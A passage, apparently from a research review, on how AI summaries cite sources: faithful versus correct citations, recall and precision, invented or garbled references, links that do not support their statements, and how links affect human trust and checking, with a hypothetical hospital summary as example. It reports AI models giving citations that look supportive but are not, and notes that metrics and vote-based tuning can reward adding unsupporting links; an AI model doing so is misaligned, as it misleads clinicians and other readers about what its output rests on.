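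No citation method is best at everything. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared citing while writing with adding citations afterwards, mostly using a small Llama model. On a set of claims for fact-checking, citing while writing scored 94% for correctness but included only 27% of the sources it should have cited. Adding citations afterwards scored 75% for correctness and included 74% of the sources.

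Soni and Demner-Fushman (2026), in *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs*, ran a similar comparison on hospital notes in which clinicians had marked the sentences essential for answering a patient's question. Llama 4 cited 47.6% of the essential sentences when it answered first and added citations later, 41.8% when it did both together, and 32.8% when it worked only from sentences selected in advance. A simple similarity filter selected those sentences instead of the model, so this isn't a fair test of quoting first. But it shows the risk in any method that selects before writing, since the model can't restore a fact that the selection dropped.

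### Whether the model used the source it cites

A source can support a statement without being where the model got it. For example, a model asked for the capital of Germany might answer "Berlin" from its training, then find a retrieved page that agrees and cite it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this citation correct but not faithful. A citation is *correct* if the document supports the statement, and *faithful* if, in addition, the model retrieved the document and it influenced what the model wrote.

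Researchers looked for unfaithful citations in Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to answer from documents. They collected its cited answers to real search questions and took short phrases from them, such as "Emperor penguin". They added each phrase to the end of another document, where it was not evidence for the answer, and asked the question again. When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered document for it in 12% of cases if the document was random, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had already cited it for something else.

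Wallat and colleagues summarise this as a lack of faithfulness in up to 57% of citations. That overstates the result, because the experiment covered only one model and measured how often a planted phrase led to a citation, not how many of the model's ordinary citations are unfaithful. The experiment does show that matching words can be enough to produce a citation, which is how the apixaban sentence could end up citing the March letter.

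The anaesthetist mainly needs the cited letter to support the statement. If it does, she can rely on the statement however the model produced it. Faithfulness becomes useful once she has found an error and wants to know where it came from. For example, a nurse's note might wrongly record that the patient had stopped apixaban, and the model might take the statement from that note but cite the cardiologist's letter. Opening the letter would show her that the statement is wrong, but not that the misleading note is still in the file.

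Links added by a separate search cannot show which sources the model used. *C²-Cite* (2026) describes another approach, which uses the model's internal signals to trace a finished answer back to its sources but requires extra computing. Terms also vary between papers. When a source does not support the content, *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) calls this a faithfulness failure, while Wallat and colleagues would call it an incorrect citation.

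### Citation recall and precision

Two measures describe how well a set of citations supports a text. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined them as follows:

citation recall = statements that their citations fully support ÷ all statements that need support

citation precision = citations that help support their statement ÷ all citations

Suppose the hip patient's summary had only four statements, with five citations between them.

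| Statement | Citations | What the sources establish |
|---|---|---|
| He has atrial fibrillation | A: cardiology clinic letter | All of it |
| His blood count and kidney function were normal in May | B: blood count; C: kidney tests | Half each |
| He is allergic to penicillin | D: GP allergy record | All of it |
| He stopped apixaban in March | E: cardiologist's March letter | Not that he stopped |

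Three of the four statements are fully supported, so recall is 75%. Four of the five citations count towards precision, so precision is 80%. B and C both count because together they fully support the statement, and neither does alone. If the kidney tests were missing, B would no longer count, even though it would still support half the statement.

A developer could improve these scores without making the page safer. For example, deleting link E would raise precision to 100% but leave the false sentence in place. The name "recall" can also mislead. The score measures how much of the *summary* has support, not how much of the *file* the summary includes, and the 2011 chart affects neither recall nor precision.

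Liu and colleagues used the measures to audit four search engines in early 2023, including Bing Chat and Perplexity. Average recall was 51.5% and average precision was 74.5%. Those products have changed too much for the figures to describe current ones. Later researchers still use the two measures, but often with different rules, so the same score can mean quite different things in different studies. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which uses a model as the judge, a citation passes the precision test if it supports some key points of the statement. Letter E might well pass under this rule, since it records a change to apixaban in March.

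### Invented sources and wrong details

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose. The first is the easiest to check, since a reader only has to look the source up. In a closed file, software can rule out invented sources by accepting only citations to pages that exist, but a model that writes references from memory has no such safeguard.

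On 10 March 2026, Seifi and Seyfi (2026), in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, asked three models, with web search switched off, for references on ten topics in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and strokes. Of the 300 references, 85 (28.3%) did not exist. The rate was 8% for DeepSeek-V3, 27% for GPT-5.3 and 50% for Grok-4. Just over half of the invented references had no identifier, the code that leads to a publication's record, compared with 26% of the rest. A missing identifier is therefore a reason for suspicion, but having one is only weak evidence that a reference exists. DeepSeek supplied identifiers for all eight of its invented references, and across the three models, three invented references had identifiers that worked.

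Even when a source exists, the reference may describe it wrongly. In February and March 2026, Bernstein, Bol and colleagues put 350 queries based on American orthopaedic guidelines to ChatGPT-5, with web search available (*Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, 2026). It produced 2,736 references, of which only 49.34% were correct in every bibliographic detail. The article's ID number in PubMed, an index of medical research, was wrong in 37.28% of references, and the title was wrong in 30.70%. Sometimes the model blended the titles of two similar studies. Only 28 of the 350 answers had an error-free reference list.

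Bernstein and colleagues counted 7.13% of the references as fabricated, although their definition included real studies that PubMed does not index. The rate for GPT-5.3 in neurocritical care was much higher, at 27%. Web search is a plausible reason for the difference, but the two tests also differed in model, subject and scoring. In the 49.34% figure, a typing error in a page number counted as much as a wrong title, so many of the faulty references would still lead a patient reader to the right study. Nobody checked whether the studies supported the recommendations, so some of the error-free references may have been useless.

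Experts do not reliably catch even invented sources. Eye on Optics' *Fake citations abound in medical literature* (2026) reports an audit in *The Lancet* of 2.5 million biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. The auditors found 4,046 fake citations in 2,810 papers. That is only about one citation in 24,000, but the rate had risen more than twelvefold since 2023. All 2,810 papers had passed peer review, although a referee could have exposed any of the fakes by looking it up.

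### Real sources that do not support the statement

A working link to a real document can still lead to an irrelevant page. The anaesthetist would notice at once if the apixaban link opened an eye-clinic letter. A source that supports only part of a claim is harder to spot. If a link for "normal blood count and kidney function" opens only a blood count, she finds the blood count she expected and may not notice that the kidney tests are missing.

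In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) measured how often each of these problems occurs in research tools. They had 14 models search the web and write cited reports on 130 research questions. Software then opened every link, and a judge model assessed whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the statement citing it. Four of the models show the pattern.

| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the statement |
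|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

About half of GPT-5.4's statements lacked support, but a reader who checked only whether its links worked and looked relevant would find almost nothing wrong.

More searching made the problem worse. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, support fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. At a limit of ten calls, GPT-5.4's support had already fallen to 45.9%. Scores for links and topics stayed above 92% throughout. They suggest that the models confuse facts when they have to combine too many sources. If so, a 340-page file might cause similar confusion, but they tested only web searches.

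Onweller and colleagues scored strictly. A true statement fails their last measure, which they call factual accuracy, if the cited page does not contain the fact. The judge also marked uncertain cases as failures. If several sentences came before a single link, the software treated the link as a citation for all of them, so it will have failed some citations over sentences they were never meant to cover.

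Other tests of research tools have given different results. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* cites a 2025 benchmark in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. It also cites DRACO, a 2026 benchmark of 100 tasks in ten fields, where the best system scored only 65% for citation quality. DRACO penalises errors most heavily in medicine and law, but the 65% score covers all ten fields together, so it is not an error rate for legal work.

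In medicine, the best-known test of whether cited sources support an AI's statements is SourceCheckup, which Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) published in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of answers contained at least one statement that the cited sources did not support. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement.

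*How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version, explains the method. GPT-4 writes a question from a medical web page, and the model under test answers it with sources. GPT-4 then splits the answer into statements and compares each one with every source in the answer. GPT-4's judgements agreed with the consensus of three doctors 88% of the time. The rule is lenient in one way, because a statement passes if any source in the answer supports it, even one the model cited for something else.

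The two figures for GPT-4o suggest that unsupported statements cluster in the same answers. A sample of 72 answers from the earlier version averaged about 4.6 statements each. If 30% of statements failed at random, only about 0.7^4.6, or 19%, of answers that long would be fully supported, but just over half of GPT-4o's answers were. Those answers may have been shorter, so the comparison is rough. Still, a reviewer who finds one link that does not support its sentence has good reason to open the others.

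### Support that disappears in context

A passage can seem to support a statement when it is read out of context. Suppose the March letter said, "His daughter asked whether he could stop apixaban, and I advised against it." A tool that showed the anaesthetist only the words "stop apixaban" would appear to confirm the error. A later document can also supersede the passage. If apixaban was stopped in the March letter and restarted in one from May, the link to the March letter would be accurate, but the patient would still be on a blood thinner.

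In research, the missing context is often the kind of study or the country it applies to. For *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* (2026), Knauer, Greß and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini-high in August 2025 to search the web and update a German guideline on a rare lymphoma. The drafts presented drugs approved in the United States or Japan as the current standard of care, although the guideline was for German patients. Gemini was especially prone to presenting early trial results as settled practice. A reader who opened those sources could find real trials and approvals, but would need to know the field to see that they did not justify the recommendation.

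The OpenAI model also made plainer errors, inventing 12 studies and giving the wrong data for real ones 15 times. The wrong-data category included results from a different real trial. The model's accuracy on trial results fell from 11 out of 13 in the first half of its draft to 5 out of 13 in the second, so a reader who checked only the opening pages would have overestimated the draft's accuracy.

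*Detecting Citation Veneer* (Harada, 2026) uses the term *citation veneer* for answers that look well sourced but are wrong, incomplete or unsupported. The paper's main marker is narrower, covering only answers where the source appears to support the text but the answer is still wrong or omits a qualification that patients need. Harada tested the marker on scripted answers in several styles, with 120 answers per style. It flagged 25.8% of those imitating a hurried response and 3.3% of those imitating a careful one. These percentages are not error rates for any product, because no real model wrote the answers and Harada labelled them all alone. Harada also needed the correct answer for comparison to identify the veneer, and a reviewer at work rarely has one.

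### The decisive fact that nobody cites

A summary can have a correct citation for every sentence and still omit an important fact. In a real example from Soni and Demner-Fushman, someone asked about a mother with liver disease, and clinicians interpreted the question as whether she was being treated for her swelling. Llama 4 answered that she was taking two diuretics, gave the doses and added that staff would monitor her urine output and weight. Each sentence had a citation, and the reviewers judged that the evidence supported the clinical information. But the answer did not mention that doctors had drained fluid from around her lungs, which the clinicians had included in their own answer. It was still one of the model's best answers when scored on similarity to the clinicians' answers.

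Better citations would not have exposed the omission. A citation links a statement in the summary to a passage in the source, so a fact left out of the summary cannot have one.

Citation recall and precision can both be 100% even when a summary omits something it should contain. To measure the omission, someone has to decide independently what belongs in the summary. Soni and Demner-Fushman had clinicians mark the essential sentences in advance, and found that even Llama 4's best set-up cited fewer than half of them. Knauer and colleagues compared the two drafts with the guideline that the human committee later published. The committee had added 26 new publications, of which Gemini's draft cited one and the OpenAI model's draft cited three. Specialists can reasonably choose different studies, so not every absence was an error, but checking the drafts' own references would not have revealed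 any of the absences.

Software could list the pages that no sentence cites, but that would hardly help in the hip patient's case. If forty statements each cited a different page, 300 of the 340 pages would remain uncited, and the 2011 chart would be listed among mostly routine blood results and old appointment letters.

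## What showing citations does to trust and checking

Researchers have tested whether links lead people to check an AI's answers or merely reassure them, so far mostly with paid online participants rather than experts. Links tend to make people say they trust an answer slightly more. Links can also help people reject wrong answers, but this depends on whether people open them and what they find.

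### Links and stated trust

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 participants ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers had zero, one or five citations, depending on the participant's group. Each citation was a number that showed a web address when hovered over. Some participants saw citations to pages that a web search had matched to the answer. Others saw citations to pages picked at random from earlier participants' questions, so an answer about the Moon might cite a page about tax.

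Trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five citations could easily be due to chance. After adjustment for participants' backgrounds, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by about 0.13.

Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raise trust, but their evidence is weak. They report no separate test of the 0.13 difference, and they analysed about 3,000 ratings as if each came from a different person, which makes small differences look more certain than they are. When participants looked at a random citation, they trusted the answer no more than one without citations (7.55 versus 7.73).

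Participants who checked citations also gave lower trust ratings. They may have checked because they already had doubts, which is how Ding and colleagues interpret the result, so it doesn't show that checking lowered their trust. Finding a random citation did not noticeably reduce trust in later answers.

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran a much larger experiment and registered their plan in advance. They showed 4,927 US adults nine answers from Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above search results, on subjects such as gun control and adult vaccines. Participants rated each answer's accuracy, completeness and three similar qualities, and the researchers averaged the ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7.

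The 785 participants who saw links gave scores 0.09 points higher on average than the 814 who saw the same text without links or other cues, equivalent to raising one rating in eleven by a point. When Li and Aral randomly reshuffled participants between the groups, about 3% of the reshuffles produced a gap that large, so the effect is probably real but very small.

In some answers, the researchers replaced one link with a broken or irrelevant one. Trust fell by only 0.02 points, which could be chance. The researchers conclude that links raise trust even when the links are invalid or invented. The evidence for this is good for broken links. They tested irrelevant links on only two topics, and that estimate is too imprecise to rule out that such links cancelled the whole 0.09-point gain.

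A better example is Google's own mistaken answer about how governments fight inflation. It included higher spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for falling prices, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Anyone who opened the link would have seen the problem in the title. Yet inflation was one of only three topics on which links clearly raised trust.

Li and Aral also tested coloured highlighting. Participants learned that green meant Google had found similar content online, and that orange meant it had found different content or nothing relevant. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points compared with plain text, and trust was 0.34 points lower for answers with only orange than for answers with both colours. Participants with highlighting also spent five seconds less on each page. Their lower trust did not make them look longer, perhaps because they had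 no links to open.

On Search Arena, a site where people vote for one of two AI answers based on web searches, users also preferred answers with more citations. Even irrelevant citations were associated with higher preference (*Search Arena*, 2025). A developer who tuned a product to win such votes would have a reason to add links whether or not they supported the text.

### Links and wrong answers

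A trust rating doesn't show whether someone would accept a wrong answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured this directly in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 US participants an AI called Theta to help answer eight factual questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil.

The researchers prepared Theta's replies in advance, and half were wrong. Some replies gave only an answer, while others added an explanation, three links to real and relevant web pages, or both. Participants could open the links but were not supposed to search elsewhere.

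| Share of participants who gave Theta's answer | Theta right | Theta wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot got wrong, so without explanations or links, participants agreed with wrong answers more than right ones. Explanations raised agreement with both kinds of answer. Links without an explanation cut agreement with wrong answers by 10 points and raised agreement with right ones by 6. The 6-point rise was not statistically significant by itself, but the difference between the two effects was.

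An AI summary with citations is most like the last row, because its prose serves as an explanation. Adding links to an explanation raised the catch rate from 17.2% to 23.1%, so participants still accepted more than three quarters of the wrong answers. Links also made participants more confident when Theta was wrong. Without an explanation, their average confidence in their own answers rose from 4.92 to 5.43 out of seven, although more than two thirds of them had accepted Theta's wrong answer.

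When Theta was wrong, participants answered correctly in 37.0% of cases where they opened a source, 24.2% where they had links but opened none, and 19.5% where they had no links. More careful people may be more likely to open links, so the sources may not explain the whole difference. Participants who had opened a relevant page still gave the wrong answer 63% of the time.

Some of Theta's wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One said Brazil had more than two thirds of the continent's people, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. Participants could notice such contradictions without opening a link, but they still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers that had them, compared with 83.3% of the wrong answers with consistent explanations.

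### How often people open sources

In everyday searching, people rarely open the sources cited in an AI answer. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) followed a panel of Google users and found that 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview led to a click on a source it cited. Users clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to pages with an Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. The two sets of pages came from different searches, so the Overview may not have caused the whole difference.

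People open few sources even when their task is to judge an answer. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to evaluate the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. They clicked and hovered over references most with ChatGPT, at rates of about 12% and 22% respectively. The students mostly rated their satisfaction above four out of five, even for systems with poor references.

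| Study | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Google panel | Visits to pages with an AI Overview that led to a click on a cited source | 1% |
| Ding and colleagues | Answers with citations where the participant hovered over one | 9.8% |
| Ouyang and Narechania | Clicks on references in ChatGPT, the highest of nine systems | about 12% |
| Kim and colleagues | Replies with links where the participant opened at least one | 25.8% |

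The rates count different things, so only the broad pattern is worth comparing. They also don't show how much people differ. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source, while 45 opened one every time they could. The number of citations may also affect how often people check. In Ding's experiment, 58% of participants who saw five citations per answer checked at least one during the session, compared with 25% of those who saw one per answer.

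### People who always check and people who never do

People who don't open a citation may still check the answer elsewhere. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) used a browser extension to record every page that 199 online participants visited while answering six multiple-choice questions. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, its links, and a button that opened a Google search. The chatbot was wrong on three of the six.

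Eighty-two participants consulted non-AI websites on all six questions, and 63 did so on none. Participants reached only 1% of the non-AI pages they visited through links from the chatbot, so counting clicks on citations would have missed nearly all the checking.

People were not detectably more or less likely to visit other websites when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. Almost all the variation was between people rather than between questions. Those who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to visit other websites. Yazan and colleagues treat this trust as an attitude participants already had, but they measured it after the task, so some people may have trusted chatbots less because their checking had uncovered errors.

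When participants thought a question was too hard for the chatbot, they were more likely to visit other websites and to reject its answer, including when it was right, which is under-reliance. Half the participants used a version with a friendly tone and emojis, and they agreed with wrong answers more often than those who used the neutral version.

Checking other sources did not reliably protect people from the chatbot's mistakes. When the chatbot was wrong, neither the number of ordinary web pages participants visited nor the number of other AI tools they consulted significantly predicted a right answer. A likely reason is that participants who searched could easily find a page that repeated the error. The researchers wrote most of the questions around conflicting sources, and they chose the most common misleading answer in search results as the chatbot's wrong answer.

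### Why the findings differ

The questionnaire results from the three experiments largely agree. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, links made participants more confident and led them to rate even Theta's wrong answers as better justified. Links also raised trust in the other two experiments. Kim's results look more favourable because the researchers also recorded whether people accepted wrong answers, which Ding, Li and their colleagues did not.

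Stated trust predicted behaviour poorly here too. In Li and Aral's data, each extra point of trust was associated with 1.1 fewer seconds on a page, and trust explained only about 0.1% of the variation in time. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested a display that links an AI's claims about research papers to evidence. Its 26 participants trusted the AI less with the display, but their reliance on its answers did not change significantly. A study this small could have missed a modest change.

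The content of the sources also matters. Theta's links led to relevant and mostly accurate pages, so a participant who opened one had a fair chance of finding something that contradicted a wrong answer. Ding's random pages had nothing to do with the answer, so they could not contradict it. His relevant pages came from a search for the answer's own text, which would tend to find pages that agreed with it. The apixaban sentence could resemble either experiment, depending on whether it cited the March letter or the nurse's mistaken note.

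The studies also gave participants different reasons to check. Ding, Li and their colleagues paid a fixed sum and asked only for ratings, so nobody gained by finding an error. Kim's participants were also paid a fixed sum, but they had a right answer to find. Opening a source was associated with spending about twice as long on a question (2.1 minutes against 1.1). Yazan and colleagues paid £12.50 an hour plus 10p for each question, which is equivalent to about 29 seconds' pay. By the earlier inequality for when a check is worthwhile, few of their participants should have checked, yet 82 looked at other websites every time. Habit or conscientiousness probably explains this better than the money does.

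In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 people chatbot answers with various indicators of confidence or sources. The indicators slightly changed how people saw the answers, but the effects disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. Reviewers at work rarely get such feedback, so their first impressions may last longer. The study's participants were sceptical of medical answers whichever indicator they carried.

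Before the experiment, Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users. One took a high-confidence label to mean that the system had already checked its answer: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". The comment was about confidence, but a row of links could give a reviewer the same idea.

Wording that admits doubt might encourage people to open sources. In a pilot with six participants, Sohn, Hong and Park found that people checked 70% of sources when the answer began "I'm not sure" and 30% when it did not (*Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*).

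### What carries over to experts

None of these experiments tested professionals reviewing their own cases, so the percentages should not be used to predict how reviewers behave. Theta's high error rate and the low stakes could distort the results in opposite directions, as in other experiments with seeded errors.

The finding most likely to carry over to experts is that a source helps when the reader opens it and it contradicts the summary. An expert should benefit more than an online participant because she knows, for example, that halving a dose of apixaban is different from stopping it. But she still has to find the right line, and Kim's participants often failed to get the answer from a relevant page. Showing her the passage itself would at least mean she doesn't have to open the source and search it.

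Links probably reassure experts too, though perhaps less than other readers. In Li and Aral's experiment, links raised trust more among people without a college degree than among those with one, but general education is a poor measure of expertise. Feeling knowledgeable may not protect readers from errors, since Yazan's participants were more likely to accept the chatbot's wrong answers on topics they felt familiar with.

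Results for random citations apply least well here, because a summariser that can cite only the patient's own file will rarely link to something absurd. Its bad links are more likely to resemble the one to the March letter. An anaesthetist who only glances at a source like that could end up more confident than if she had never opened it.

Professionals may also divide into those who nearly always check and those who almost never do, though nobody has shown this for reviewers of AI summaries. If there is such a split, a hospital's average rate of opening links could hide the second group. An average of 50% might mean that every anaesthetist opens half the links, or that half of them open every link and the other half sign without opening any.

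## Showing reviewers the evidence or the AI's verdict

The software could print the relevant line of the cardiologist's March letter beside the sentence about apixaban. It could also print a second AI's opinion there, such as "Supported by the March letter". The line from the letter is an *evidence passage*, source text rather than an AI's account of it. The opinion is a *verdict*, an AI's judgement that a statement is right or wrong, with or without reasons.

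Research on automation has long made a similar distinction. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided the tasks a machine can take over into gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), who compared passages with AI explanations at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, draw on this research to explain their results. They write that automating information gathering often improves people's performance, whereas automating the decision makes people less able to notice the machine's errors and recover from them. People who leave the decision to a machine tend to disengage, and then know less about the case when something goes wrong.

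An anaesthetist who is shown the evidence passage has to decide for herself whether halving a dose is the same as stopping it, whereas a verdict makes that decision for her. The distinction isn't perfectly sharp, because the software also selects which line of the letter to print.

### Explanations and wrong answers

Designers often hope that an AI's reasons will help people notice its mistakes. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested this with 1,626 people recruited online. Some judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, and others answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as they were. It gave a suggestion with a confidence score and, for some participants, an explanation, which was usually a set of highlighted phrases for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions.

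Explanations did not significantly improve overall accuracy. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy on the AI's mistakes by about five points. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could already see those mistakes themselves and learned to rely on the AI less.

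*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared ChatGPT's explanations with passages. Eighty online participants each judged 20 claims that other people had written to be hard to check against Wikipedia. The 2023 version of ChatGPT was right about 78% of the claims.

| What participants saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
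|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Both the explanation and the passages | 87% | 43% |
| One explanation for each side | 73% | 56% |

Overall, participants were about as accurate with passages (73%) as with explanations (74%), but they took 2.5 minutes per claim with passages and 1.0 with explanations. Participants given both took 2.7 minutes, so they probably read the passages, but when ChatGPT was wrong, their accuracy was still 11 points lower than that of participants given only passages. That gap is uncertain because each group had only 16 people. Showing arguments for both sides removed most of the harm from wrong explanations, but also most of the extra benefit from right ones.

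A more recent experiment found no such harm. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested 208 online participants, who saw an AI's verdicts on eight claims. Half the verdicts were wrong. Participants could open two evidence documents in the same window with one click. They accepted 36% of the wrong verdicts when given no explanation, and 32% or 39% when given one, depending on its type. These differences were not statistically significant.

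Easy access to the evidence may be the reason. Almost two thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, far more than in the experiments with web links. But explanations reduced reading. Without an explanation, 83% of participants opened all the evidence, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. Everyone saw the AI's verdict, so the experiment tested only the effect of adding reasons to it. Participants could also choose "do more research" instead of committing to an answer, which made it easy to decline the AI's verdict.

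### Nine ways to show one fact-check

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, showed different raters different parts of an AI's fact-checks. They used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini had given to real users. Trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate.

The Google DeepMind researchers trained a model to check a sentence in five steps. It split the sentence into claims, searched the web, copied useful quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. They used the share of runs that gave this verdict as the model's confidence.

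The model was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences, and the majority vote of unaided raters was right on 80.6%. On the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 62% or less, the raters were right more often than the model (71.3% against 60.5%). Jain and colleagues compared ten conditions on these 280 sentences because asking a person is most worthwhile there. One group of raters had no help, and nine groups saw different selections from the fact-check. All the raters could search the web, and those with help read several warnings that the help might mislead them.

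| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

These figures are averages for individual raters, so the unaided figure is lower than the 71.3% from majority votes. A caption in the paper lists the unaided figure as 69.3%, but only the 67.3% in the text is consistent with the two figures beside it. The 45% is an estimate calculated from the other numbers in its row: (69.8 − 0.605 × 86) ÷ 0.395.

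Quotations helped when the model was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Verdicts with reasoning helped more when the model was right, but when it was wrong, raters did much worse than they would have alone. Search results without selected quotations made almost no difference (68.7%), although raters spent longest on them. A "debate" between two fact-checks with opposite verdicts didn't help either (64.9%).

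The harm from verdicts is better established than the benefit from quotations. A fall as large as the one under wrong verdicts with reasoning would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. An overall gain as large as the one from quotations would occur by chance about once in 43 times, but the researchers compared each of nine displays with giving no help. If none of the nine had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 37% chance (1 − 0.95⁹) that at least one would look significant at the 5% level. The quotation display was also not significantly better overall than the one with reasoning and verdicts.

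In a further test, raters still relied too much on the AI even though they could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their answers right. On the sentences the model got wrong, unaided raters were right 67.1% of the time with the bonus, compared with about 61% without it, but raters who saw the model's wrong verdicts and reasoning still scored well below that. In the maze experiments, by contrast, over-reliance had varied with the money at stake. The bonus also reduced the advantage of quotations over no help to 3.5 points, which was no longer significant.

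In a later wave, quotations no longer made a significant difference. This time people who had taken part before could return, and many had practised on similar tasks. Unaided raters now got 74.1% of the 280 sentences right, while raters who saw the model's entire output, including its verdicts and confidence, got 70.0%, which was significantly lower. The model was the same, but the raters had become better at the task, so its evidence could help them less and accepting its verdicts was more likely to lower their accuracy.

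### Dividing items between the AI and people

Jain and colleagues restricted the comparison to uncertain sentences because they also wanted to divide the work. The AI would decide every sentence on which its confidence was above 62%, and people would decide the rest. Its accuracy on the 1,638 confident sentences was about 92.4%, so with unaided raters voting on the other 280, the total is:

(1,638 × 92.4% + 280 × 71.3%) ÷ 1,918 = 89.3%

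That is better than the AI alone (87.7%) or the raters alone (80.6%). In an additional round, several raters with quotations voted on each uncertain sentence, and the combined accuracy rose to 91.3%, which implies that their votes were right on about 85% of the 280 sentences. Jain and colleagues note that practice may have helped, because earlier participants could join this round. They also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, which tends to inflate the result. In the later wave, dividing the sentences gave 90.3% accuracy with unaided votes and 90.5% with quotations, so almost all the benefit came from the division.

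The method helped much less on a wider range of tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up led by Jain, tested it on 952 questions, including science problems, long reading passages and conversations with possibly deceptive chatbots. The AI alone scored 68.9%, and the best division scored 69.3%. The study was far too small to distinguish a gain of 0.4 points from chance.

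The AI was wrong and the raters' vote right on only 8.9% of items, so even choosing perfectly between them would have raised accuracy to only about 78%. The AI's confidence could not be used to identify those items because it was similar for right and wrong answers, and on the deception tasks it predicted correctness no better than chance. All the raters were lay people, and specialists might have corrected many more of the science answers.

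Xu and colleagues also showed raters the AI's two most likely answers, with reasons, for the questions on which it was least confident. Raters' accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the AI's main answer was right. When it was wrong, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, which seems too strong because the raters did no worse on the AI's errors than they had done alone. But the help made little difference in the cases where human judgement was most needed.

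Dividing the work has a further drawback for someone who has to sign for the whole page. In the Google DeepMind study, the AI made about 236 errors, and about 125 were in sentences it was confident about, so more than half its errors would never have reached a person. Confidence measured only how consistent the model's verdicts were, so a model that misread the March letter in the same way on every run would get a high confidence score for its verdict on apixaban.

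### Passages, explanations and the full text

The CSIRO experiment is closer to reviewing a summary, because every participant had an AI's statement to check against a known source. Irons and colleagues gave 162 online participants 15 AI-written answers about three news articles on threatened animals. The answers covered where the study took place, what technology it used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions. On average, 30% of the answers participants saw were wrong. For example, one wrong answer placed research on capercaillie, a large grouse, in Alberta, when the article said it was in Scotland.

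Participants marked each answer correct or incorrect. A third had the full article as a PDF, a third had the three paragraphs whose words best matched the answer, and a third had an AI's explanation of whether the answer was right.

| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Judgements that were right | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
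| Seconds per answer | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Wrong answers caught (derived) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
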